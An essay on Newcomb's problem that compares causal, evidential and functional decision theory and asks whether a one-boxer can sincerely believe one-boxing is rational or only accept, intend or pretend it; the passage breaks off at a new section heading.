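# Believing that one-boxing is right, or only acting as if it were

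## Newcomb's problem and what there is to believe about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick asks the reader to imagine a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including the reader's own. The being has already used one such prediction to decide whether to put a large sum of money in a box.

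In Newcomb's problem, people who leave a smaller, certain sum on the table tend to end up much richer than people who take it. Yet by the time they choose, the large sum is either in the box or not, and their choice cannot change that. Most of the literature is about which choice is rational. Another question is whether someone who fully accepts that her choice cannot put the money there can sincerely believe that leaving the smaller sum is rational, or whether she can at most act as if she believed it, by training herself, binding herself or pretending. Answering this requires knowing what exactly she would believe, and there are several candidates.

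### The boxes and the two calculations

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state the problem with specific numbers in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has since left. The agent knows all of this and may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

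| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to compare the options is to ask how much money to expect given each choice. If the agent one-boxes, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it and filled the box:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If she two-boxes, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw that instead, and left box B empty:

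0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000

So one-boxing comes out ahead by $979,000.

(This reads "right 99% of the time" as meaning right about 99% of one-boxers and also about 99% of two-boxers. The overall record alone would not be enough. If 99 people in every 100 one-box, a lazy predictor can write down "one box" for everybody and be right 99% of the time, and the rare two-boxer will collect $1,001,000.)

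The predictor doesn't need to be anywhere near this good. Let *p* be her accuracy. The two options have equal conditional values when

*p* × 1,000,000 = (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000 + *p* × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*, so 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000 and *p* = 0.5005. By this way of counting, one-boxing is the better bet if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure payment, so the box only has to be full a tenth of a percentage point more often for one-boxers than for two-boxers.

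The other way to compare the options ignores the predictor's accuracy. If box B is full, taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 and taking only B gives $1,000,000. If B is empty, taking both gives $1,000 and taking only B gives nothing. Two-boxing adds $1,000 in either case. It therefore dominates one-boxing, which in decision theory means that it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. This argument still applies if the predictor is 100% accurate. Some people think a perfect predictor settles the matter in favor of one-boxing, since the choice is then between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* rejects this as too quick, because although the one-boxer is certain to get her million, she would still have done better by taking both.

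Dominance arguments can go badly wrong, though, and the encyclopedia entry opens with an example. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying changes how likely he is to pass. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states of the world are independent of the act.

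I think most of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem can be traced to that word "independent".

Box B's contents are causally independent of the agent's choice, because nothing the agent does now can affect the prediction. But they are not statistically independent of it, because anyone who learned the choice would revise their estimate of what the box holds. Someone who thinks the dominance argument requires only causal independence will take both boxes, while someone who thinks it also requires statistical independence will reject it here for the same reason she rejects the student's argument.

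### Three theories and their verdicts

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. A causal decision theorist begins with her credence *q* (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that box B is full. Since her act cannot alter the contents, she uses the same *q* for both options. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she takes both boxes whatever *q* is. If she knows herself well, she also expects the predictor to have predicted this. Her *q* is then about 0.01 and her expected payoff is about $11,000, which she regards as $1,000 more than she would have got by one-boxing.

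Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had done. An evidential decision theorist uses the probability of a full box *given* each act, which produces the figures of $990,000 and $11,000, and she one-boxes. She need not think that her act produces the money. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss does nothing to the second, and she thinks of her choice and the box in the same way. (Yudkowsky and Soares note one exception. If she is already certain that she will two-box, the standard version of EDT no longer prescribes one-boxing.)

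Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or modelled. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed it under that name, compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to the same sum. A functional decision theorist therefore doesn't treat her decision and a competent prediction of it as independent. She weighs "I one-box and the box is 99% likely to be full" against "I two-box and the box is 99% likely to be empty", and she one-boxes. An evidential decision theorist uses the same probabilities, but the functional decision theorist uses them because she holds that the prediction depends on her decision, a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive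 dependence.

### Four things a one-boxer might believe

Someone who says "I believe in one-boxing" could have any of these in mind:

1. People who one-box end up richer than people who two-box.
2. I will one-box.
3. One-boxing is the rational act.
4. My choice makes a difference to what is in the box.

It helps to compare each of them with the causal belief that makes the problem hard, which is that nothing the agent does now can affect whether box B contains money.

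Almost everyone agrees that one-boxers end up richer. This follows from the predictor's record and the rule she uses to fill the box, and it involves no backwards influence. Causal decision theorists accept this, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually reply that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, so one-boxing is irrational even if one-boxers prosper. People often talk past each other on this point. One person points to the millionaires and the other answers that the box is already full or empty, but these claims don't contradict each other.

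"I will one-box" is a forecast of one's own behaviour. It is consistent with the causal belief too, and even with the belief that one-boxing is a mistake, since people often foresee that they will do something they think unwise. If a causal decision theorist becomes sure that she will one-box, she should become 99% confident that box B is full. By her own method, one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000, so she still thinks she ought to take both boxes.

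Believing that one-boxing is rational does not by itself contradict the causal belief, though people usually expect it to. The causal belief is about what the act brings about, while the claim about rationality is about how to rank acts. They conflict only given a further premise, that only an act's causal effects bear on whether it is rational. That premise is CDT, or the core of it. Someone who holds both the causal belief and CDT therefore cannot consistently believe that one-boxing is rational. Someone who holds the causal belief and EDT can, and if she is wrong, her mistake is about rationality rather than about the boxes.

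"My choice makes a difference to what is in the box" is ambiguous. If "makes a difference" means "causes", the claim contradicts the causal belief, and anyone who holds both is confused. If it means that the choice affects what one should *expect* to find in the box, it is true on everybody's view. Functional decision theorists take it to mean that the contents depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure, though her physical act has no effect on them. That reading is disputed, but they don't offer it as a claim about causes.

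An agent with accurate causal beliefs can easily be sincere in believing that one-boxers tend to get rich and in predicting what she herself will do. It is harder for her to sincerely believe that one-boxing is rational, and hardest if she starts out convinced by the causal decision theorist's premise.

### What philosophers answer

The best-known figures on professional opinion come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023) discuss in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31.19% of the 1,071 people who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards one box, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) The other 714 of the survey's 1,785 respondents (40%) skipped the question or said that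 they didn't know the problem well enough.

Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 21% of decision theorists favoured one box and 73% favoured two. There were only 48 of them, so this is roughly ten people against thirty-five. The post calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong". A two-boxer could equally say that they favour two boxes because they have studied the problem properly, and the survey results don't show which reading is correct.

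The survey's wording was also ambiguous. The question was only "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", whereas the trolley question included "what ought one do?" and the experience machine question included "would you enter?" A philosopher who ticked "one box" may have meant that one-boxing is rational, that she would do it, or both. The 31% is therefore an uncertain guide to how many philosophers believe that one-boxing is rational.

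### Belief and its neighbours

Belief is only one of several attitudes a person can take towards the claim. An everyday case, adapted from Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, shows how these attitudes differ. Ana is meeting Ben for lunch at one o'clock, and Ben is nearly always late.

Ana *believes* that Ben will be late because his record convinced her, not because she decided to believe it. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, treats a belief as a bundle of tendencies. A believer tends to say yes when asked whether the thing is true, draw conclusions from it, use it as a premise, act in ways that would be appropriate if it were true, and be surprised if it turns out false. She also tends to feel that it is true when she considers the matter.

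Ana may nonetheless decide to take it for granted that Ben will be on time. She gets there a few minutes early, makes no back-up plan and stops herself from going over the previous occasions. This is *acceptance*, which means using a proposition as a premise in deciding, whether or not one believes it. This sense of the term owes much to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose definition Alston adapts. On Alston's account, acceptance brings nearly all the tendencies that belief brings, usually in a less confident form, but not the tendency to feel that the proposition is true. Acceptance is also voluntary, while belief is not, or at least not directly.

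Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, stresses that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context that one would not accept in another. The stock example is a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence in court while believing him guilty. Soter explains that Cohen and Bratman draw the boundaries of acceptance differently. For Cohen, a person accepts whatever she uses as a premise in practical reasoning, whether or not she believes it. Soter follows Bratman in singling out the cases where a person relies on something other than what she believes. On Soter's account, those cases take effort because the person still has the belief and must keep stopping it from guiding her reasoning as it normally would. If she is tired or distracted, she may start acting on the belief again.

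Ana's *intention* is to be at the restaurant at one. It concerns her own conduct and settles what she will do. Intentions differ from passing wishes in Bratman's work on planning. According to the review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that once a person adopts a plan, it governs what she does afterwards, and she needs a special reason to drop it. Ana's punctuality is a *disposition*, a settled tendency to act in a certain way when a certain situation arises. She had it before Ben suggested lunch, and she may never have thought about it.

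Finally, Ana might tell Ben she is confident he will be on time, but quietly ask the kitchen to hold the food until half past. This is *pretence*, because her plans are based on the belief that he will be late. Acceptance, as Bratman insists, is not mere pretence, because if Ana accepted that Ben would be on time, she wouldn't ask the kitchen to wait.

Someone facing the two boxes has the same range of options. Suppose the dominance argument has convinced her that two-boxing is rational. She might still accept, as a premise for this one decision, that leaving the $1,000 is right. She might have formed a firm intention last week to one-box. She might be generally disposed to leave money behind. Or she might talk like a one-boxer while planning to take both boxes. In all four cases she lacks the belief that one-boxing is rational, but only the last involves deceit. Asking whether a one-boxer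 "really believes it or is just faking" therefore leaves out the first three.

### The standard and the method

"One-boxing is right" can be a verdict on an act or advice about how to choose. The philosopher William MacAskill explains this distinction with chess in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. Good players rely on rules such as not bringing the queen out too early, though these rules aren't part of what it means to win.

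Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for which acts are right or rational, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. The two can differ greatly. MacAskill's example from ethics is utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Some people who learn that theory and try to apply it directly may do less good than before, perhaps because they start to seem to use others as means to an end. By the utilitarian standard, they would have done better to follow ordinary rules about honesty and kindness.

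In MacAskill's view, CDT and EDT are criteria that assess acts directly, whereas most of what Yudkowsky and Soares say in favour of FDT concerns which procedure it pays an agent to run. He complains that this makes it odd to line the three up as rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares do present FDT as a normative theory of rational choice, so they would hardly accept that they are only giving advice about methods. (Whether a correct theory must also recommend its own use is a separate question.)

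A would-be one-boxer can follow the rule "leave the thousand" as her procedure, and have excellent reasons for following it, while her criterion still counts the act as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal decision theorist in much the same position, who thinks it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, but irrational to one-box once the boxes are in place.

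## The causal view: one may want to be a one-boxer without believing one-boxing is right

Many causal decision theorists would like to be one-boxers but also think that one-boxing is a mistake. They see no contradiction in this, because they think it is better to be a one-boxer when the predictor makes her prediction, but better to take both boxes after she has left. If they are right, a person can have excellent reasons to become a one-boxer without any reason to believe that one-boxing is rational.

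### The case for taking both boxes

Gibbard and Harper (1978) gave an early statement of causal decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They think it rational for someone weighing a major decision to ask, of each act, what would happen if she performed it. For the two boxes, this question leads back to the dominance argument that she would have $1,000 more if she took both, whatever is in box B.

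An obvious objection is that if she were to one-box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the box would be full. English does allow this way of talking. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper critical of Gibbard and Harper, describes a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. It seems true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Philosophers call this a "backtracking" reading, because it adjusts the past to fit the supposed present. Gibbard and Harper need a conditional that doesn't backtrack, and even this critic thinks they can stipulate one. They then have to defend using it to guide choices. They might do so with the same example, since getting up early won't help the man if he wishes this morning that he had gone to bed at ten.

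In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis says that one-boxers and two-boxers are persuaded by different conditionals. One-boxers are persuaded by "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", which is a reasonable prediction. Two-boxers are persuaded that if they had left the second box behind, they would have ended up $1,000 worse off. On Lewis's view, the chooser controls only whether she gets the thousand, because the million is either there or it isn't, whatever she chooses.

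Nozick illustrates this in his 1969 paper by imagining a friend on the far side of the boxes who can see into the back of B. She isn't allowed to speak, but you know that if she could, she would tell you to take both boxes, whether she saw a million dollars or nothing.

### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers usually answer that they end up with more money. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer called Erica agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, whatever the prediction was. She still thinks she chose correctly, and she asks why Chloe, a two-boxer, isn't rich if she is so smart.

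Gibbard and Harper reply, in a passage Lewis quotes, that a good predictor who pays generously for irrationality she foresees will make irrational people rich. Lewis prefers to say that such people are "pre-rewarded", so that nobody thinks the irrational act causes the payment. He says the two-boxers never had a million dollars to turn down.

Some arithmetic helps here. Take 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers, and a predictor who is right about exactly 99% of each.

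| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box B full | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Box B empty | 10 people, $0 each | 990 people, $1,000 each |

Two-boxers do better in each row of the table but much worse overall, because nearly all of them are in the bottom row. Both sides read the table correctly. A two-boxer says that the fair comparison is within a row, between people who had the same money in front of them. A one-boxer replies that people don't end up in a row by chance, since the row correlates with their choice.

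Lewis hoped to show that the "rewarded irrationality" point was neutral, so that one-boxers would have to accept it too, but he concluded that it isn't. In the ordinary problem, the predictor fills the box for people who do what causal decision theorists call irrational. To test the point, Lewis imagined her announcing that she will instead fill it for people who do what *evidential* decision theorists call irrational, whichever act that is.

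Lewis proves that this new problem is impossible. An evidential decision theorist prefers one-boxing if the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by a margin of more than 0.001 (the thousand as a fraction of the million). There are three cases:

- Suppose two-boxing is the irrational act by this standard. Then the predictor fills the box for two-boxers, so the million is nearly certain given two-boxing and very unlikely given one-boxing. That makes two-boxing the rational act.
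- Suppose one-boxing is the irrational act. The same reasoning makes it the rational one.
- Suppose the acts are tied. Then neither is irrational and the box is always empty, so two-boxing wins by $1,000 and they aren't tied after all.

So an evidential decision theorist who knows the rules can never expect the irrational act to be the more profitable one. If she learns that the predictor richly rewards some act in advance, that makes the act rational by her standard. Lewis calls the result a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently dismiss the one-boxers' millions and one-boxers can consistently reject that dismissal.

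Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, is more critical of the reply. He points out that causal decision theory will unsurprisingly class the acts it prescribes as rational and the others as irrational, so the reply establishes only that the theory is consistent. To do more, a two-boxer would have to undermine the idea that the one-boxers' wealth counts in favour of evidential decision theory at all, and Meacham discusses two attempts to do so.

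Gibbard and Harper's attempt makes both boxes transparent. Someone who can see the money has no use for her choice as evidence about it, so evidential decision theorists now take both boxes as well. The predictor foresees this, and they tend to leave with $1,000. Someone who stubbornly takes one box whatever she sees tends to leave with a million. If wealth were the test, evidential decision theory would fail it too. (This doesn't touch functional decision theorists, who one-box even here.)

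The philosopher Frank Arntzenius's attempt is about baseball. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. A causal decision theorist ignores the prediction and bets on the Yankees every time, for an expected gain of $7 over the series. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox, and expects to lose $7.

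An evidential decision theorist could avoid both results by binding herself in advance. Meacham considers the principle that a theory isn't at fault for harm that comes only to people who can't bind themselves, but he rejects it. Without that principle, he thinks, these cases do stop the appeal to wealth from favouring evidential over causal decision theory. Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), also argues that the appeal to wealth leaves the dispute unresolved. This is a good defence of the causal view, but the positive case for that view is still the argument about what would happen if she took one box, and the baseball case gives people who find that argument irrelevant no reason to change their minds.

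### Rachel and Irene

The philosopher James Joyce argues further for the causal view in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in an exchange that Yudkowsky quotes at length in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In Joyce's version, a psychologist predicts whether the chooser will refuse a sure $1,000. If the psychologist predicted that she would, the million is already in her bank account. Rachel takes the $1,000, while Irene refuses it and is rich.

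In Joyce's dialogue, Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich. Rachel says that she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the thousand, and that both she and the psychologist knew it. The thousand was therefore the most she was going to get, so it was reasonable to take it. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says yes, because it would have been better for her. Irene thinks this concedes the argument, but Rachel replies that she is only wishing for the options Irene had, and that she still thinks people of either type should take the thousand.

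Yudkowsky rejects this. He thinks being rational means, in part, that "you never end up envying someone else's mere choices". If a predictor gave money to people with a certain gene, or to people who always pick the alphabetically last option *because* it is alphabetically last, the losers could fairly complain that their decisions had nothing to do with it. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Rachel could have been one of those people just by choosing differently, so if she envies Irene's choice, she should make the same one.

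Joyce's reply requires Irene's disposition to be different from her choice. If Rachel had made Irene's choice without having her disposition, she would have turned down the thousand and gone home with nothing, because her account was empty. If she had had Irene's disposition before the psychologist examined her, she would have gone home with a million. Yudkowsky treats the two as the same, since he describes Rachel as wishing "just" that she had a disposition to choose differently and takes that to be envy of a choice. Disposition and choice do normally go together, which is why the psychologist can predict what people will choose. But people sometimes act out of character, and doing so here wouldn't change what the psychologist had already put in the account. Rachel's position therefore seems coherent, though that doesn't show her standard of rationality is the right one.

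Yudkowsky also denies that a one-boxer needs odd beliefs about causes. He says he can "just" take box B, without first believing that his choice affects it. That is true of the act, but to believe the act is *rational*, he relies on the further principle that rational agents win, and a causal decision theorist will dispute what counts as winning. He concedes that he hasn't given a knockdown criticism. He also asks whether you would spend an extra hour looking for an argument that one-boxing is reasonable, if you were confident that you would end up persuaded and then find the box full. He finds this odd, because people normally think to find out which choice is best, not to find a reason to believe that a particular choice is.

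### The robber and the drug

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people could be in roughly that position without being confused. His main example, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while. Threats are now pointless, and the robber has less reason to kill anyone because the man is in no state to call the police.

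While drugged, the man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The philosopher David Gauthier, Parfit's opponent, held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is beneficial to have. He also pointed out that the crazy acts were useful, since they convinced the robber that threats wouldn't work. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the robber sees the man swallow the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then convinces nobody and has only bad effects. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational, but that what he then did was still irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality".

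A causal decision theorist can apply the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. The drug corresponds to whatever makes her a one-boxer before the prediction, and burning the manuscripts corresponds to leaving the thousand behind, which gains her nothing because the predictor has already made the prediction. The analogy is limited because everyone agrees that burning manuscripts in order to preserve them is crazy, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether leaving the thousand is irrational. The robber case shows that a disposition can be worth having even when the acts it leads to are irrational, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is irrational.

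The "drug" might also be a belief. Gauthier suggested that people may be unable to form certain useful intentions unless they believe carrying them out would be rational. In an early version of his argument, he started from the standard self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. He argued that people would do better if they believed his theory instead, so it was rational by the standard of self-interest to switch, and he concluded that his theory was true.

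Parfit answers with an objection he credits to Shelly Kagan. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe. Either way, the self-interest theory gives no support to Gauthier's. The objection also applies to someone who reasons, "Causal decision theory says I should get myself to believe that one-boxing is rational, so one-boxing is rational."

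This relies on a distinction between two kinds of reasons for belief. An epistemic reason is a fact that makes the belief more likely to be true. A practical reason is a fact that makes the belief useful to have. The prospect of a million dollars is a very good practical reason to believe that one-boxing is rational, but it is not an epistemic reason.

In part one of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit named two ways a theory can seem to undermine itself. A theory is indirectly self-defeating when people achieve the aims it gives them less well than they otherwise would because they try to achieve those aims, or are disposed to. It is directly self-defeating when they achieve those aims less well because they successfully do what the theory prescribes. A theory is self-effacing when, by its own standard, people should get themselves to believe some other theory instead. Parfit didn't think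 that being self-effacing counted against a theory's truth, though some decision theorists hold that a correct theory could not be self-effacing.

Causal decision theory can be indirectly self-defeating for someone who is going to meet the predictor next week. Her disposition to two-box will cause the predictor to leave the opaque box empty, so being disposed to do what the theory recommends will leave her with less of what she wants. Taking both boxes is not directly self-defeating, since the act itself makes her $1,000 richer. If the best way to lose the disposition is to come to believe evidential decision theory, causal decision theory is also self-effacing for her.

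### Judging acts and dispositions separately

William MacAskill defends a version of this position in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Moral philosophers have long noted that a theory can apply to rules, motives, characters and beliefs as well as acts. MacAskill proposes to evaluate everything by whether it maximises expected utility. If expected utility is understood in terms of causal effects, this view is global causal decision theory.

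MacAskill's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. On global CDT, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person one is and offer cooperators better opportunities. MacAskill thinks this captures much of the appeal of functional decision theory without implying, as that theory does in his Bomb case, that someone should knowingly take a box with a live bomb in it. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational. In his view, the act is irrational but the disposition that leads to it is rational.

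The value of a disposition depends a lot on when one has it. Suppose a pill turns two-boxers into one-boxers. If a causal decision theorist can take it before a predictor with 99% accuracy examines her, her expected payoff rises from $11,000 to $990,000, and this time the increase is a causal effect. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the pill. Once the box is filled, the disposition will only cost her $1,000, so she should get rid of it if she can. Meacham mentions a variant in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. The pill is then worthless, because the agent can't take it early enough to affect the prediction.

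Now suppose the pill works by changing her beliefs. Before taking it, she thinks two-boxing is rational, so she thinks the belief she is about to acquire is false. Afterwards, if it has worked, she sincerely believes one-boxing is rational. She will say so when asked, use it as a premise and be surprised by arguments against it. She no longer accepts causal decision theory, at least about this case. She can't consistently hold both views at once and think "one-boxing is rational, and I only believe that because I was paid to believe something false".

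If she remembers the pill, this may be hard to avoid. Knowing that she acquired the belief for money gives her no reason to think it true, so she will need to find some independent argument for it, or forget where it came from. Parfit stresses that it isn't easy to acquire a belief when the only ground for it is that having it would be useful, and that one might need costly methods such as drugs or hypnosis. (Yudkowsky, who came to the problem through self-modifying AI, notes that a program with free access to its own source code has a much cheaper method. If it expects to face Newcomb's problem, a two-boxing program will rewrite itself to one-box.)

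A causal decision theorist could also change her behaviour without changing her beliefs. She would leave the thousand on the table while thinking this was a mistake, much as someone with a phobia takes the stairs while thinking the lift is safe. A predictor who could foresee this behaviour would pay her just as much. So she can approve of coming to believe sincerely that one-boxing is right, but while she remains a causal decision theorist, she has to regard that belief as an error.

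### Does a realistic predictor change anything?

The predictor has so far been close to magical, so intuitions about her may not be worth much. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026), a statistician at the University of Toronto, tries to avoid this problem by describing predictors that someone with a lot of money and few scruples could build today. Neal argues that people who face them should take both boxes.

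His predictor sorts people into categories, using facts such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course and how large their brains are. Suppose that 80% of people are in a category where only 5% one-box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. Predicting the majority choice in each category would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, the predictor can predict one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. She then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which evidential and causal decision theory start to disagree.

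The predictor has to deceive people to get her data, because their answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money. She first has to run fake trials on people who wrongly believe she is already accurate. The real participants must also not know too much about how she predicts. If a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only about her degree, and that nearly all philosophy students two-box, she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Evidential decision theorists would then take both boxes too, so they would no longer disagree with causal decision theorists about what to do.

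Neal's main argument goes through what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. Here the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. She fills every box if most people in the population are one-boxers, and otherwise leaves every box empty. Suppose the population is adults in Toronto, and you know that either 80% or 20% of them one-box but have no idea which. If you see yourself as a typical Torontonian, choosing one box should make you 80% confident that most people do the same:

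(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

One-boxing is then worth $800,000 by the evidential calculation, and two-boxing $201,000. But everyone in Toronto gets the same thing in box B, so the two-boxers there always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and the "why aren't you rich?" objection to two-boxing doesn't apply. One-boxers expect to do well only because they take their own choice as a sign of what their neighbours do.

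Neal thinks the standard problem is fundamentally similar but messier. The predictor succeeds because of causes, such as upbringing, reading or genes, that influence both your choice and the choices of the people she studied. Neal says that if you knew exactly how these causes worked in your case, you would clearly take both boxes. Since that is true however they work, he concludes that you should take both boxes even without knowing. Neal reports that the philosopher Arif Ahmed disputes this kind of step, because your choice is evidence about what is in the box before you learn the causes but not afterwards, so the two problems may have different answers. Neal replies by asking whether you would pay $500 to learn how the causes work. If you are going to take both boxes whatever you learn, you may as well take them now and keep the $500.

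The impersonal problem is a good test of whether the evidential calculation moves someone. It is a weaker basis for conclusions about the standard problem, because it leaves out the feature that many one-boxers care about most. In the standard problem, different people get different predictions, and one-boxers end up much richer than two-boxers. Someone who one-boxes for that reason can take both boxes in Toronto and still take one box from Newcomb's predictor.

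Neal makes an exception for near-perfect predictors. He argues that accuracy of, say, 99.99% would require simulating a person's thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. If such a simulation were conscious, the person deliberating could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. The original's choice can't affect the box, but the simulation's choice decides whether the predictor fills it. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half, and wants the original to get the money whichever she is. Then by purely causal reasoning, one-boxing rather than two-boxing is worth

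0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

A causal decision theorist in this situation can sincerely believe, without taking any pill, that one-boxing is rational. But she no longer accepts that her choice cannot put the money in the box, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that it does.

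## The evidential view: one-boxing with no false belief about causes

An evidential decision theorist can sincerely believe that one-boxing is right without a pill or a simulation. She accepts that her choice can't affect box B, but she rejects the rule that only an act's effects can count in its favour. Her position becomes harder to maintain as she learns about herself, since several philosophers argue that an evidential decision theorist who knew enough about her own mind would take both boxes.

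### Two rules and one set of facts

In a passage quoted in *Against Newcomb* (Coelho, 2025), Arif Ahmed describes the dispute as a clash between a causal and an evidential principle of choice. Neither principle is about boxes, so two people could agree on every fact about the predictor and still choose differently. In *Evidence, decision and causality* (2014), Ahmed defends the evidential principle and denies that good decisions require causal knowledge. In ordinary life it's hard to tell which principle someone follows, because the act that would cause the good result is usually also the best sign of it.

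In *Essays on Paradoxes*, Horgan holds that the ordinary concept of practical rationality contains several norms, and that two of them conflict directly in Newcomb's problem.

Horgan asks what the chooser has the power to get. If the predictor is perfect, the chooser knows that she will act as predicted, and Horgan says she knows this without any evidence about which act she will perform. Two of the four payoffs, $1,001,000 and $0, require a wrong prediction, so they are beyond her power. She can get $1,000,000 by one-boxing or $1,000 by two-boxing. A two-boxer instead works out what she can get separately for a full box and an empty one, as in the dominance argument. The one-boxer holds fixed the match between prediction and act, and the two-boxer holds fixed the contents of the box, but neither has a false belief about what is in it.

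Horgan thinks this ends in stalemate, but he tries to make the one-boxer's side more vivid with the example of a hungry prisoner who will be executed tomorrow. One box holds a delicious meal. If a perfect predictor foresaw that he would leave the meal alone, the other box holds a note that will set him free; otherwise it is empty. Horgan guesses that most two-boxers would "swallow hard and choose one box". Coelho replies, fairly, that frightening stakes can make anyone act irrationally. The example may therefore be evidence of what people would do, but not of what they would believe about it.

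Horgan's own attitude is more complicated than the belief that one-boxing is right. He says he would take one box because he would rather regret passing up $1,000 than regret being the kind of person who gets an empty box, but he doesn't claim to have shown that two-boxing is irrational. He has also recommended acting as if the choice could influence the earlier prediction, while denying that it does. This pretence is only about causation, so he can still sincerely believe that a genuine norm of rationality favours taking one box.

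Coelho objects that nobody could have the knowledge Horgan starts from. To know that my act will match the prediction, I must know both the act and the prediction, or know of a mechanism that links them. If the mechanism bypasses my deliberation, I have no decision to make, and if it leaves my deliberation free, I can't be sure of the match. The last claim seems too quick, because a long record of successful predictions about people who deliberated freely would be good evidence of a match. Leslie (1991) imagines a chooser who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could at the last moment. Each time he opened the opaque box, he found a message from the predictor that matched what he had done. He accepts that grabbing the thousand couldn't make a million disappear, but it would still be odd for him to have no opinion about whether the next prediction will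 be right.

### Why causation should have the last word

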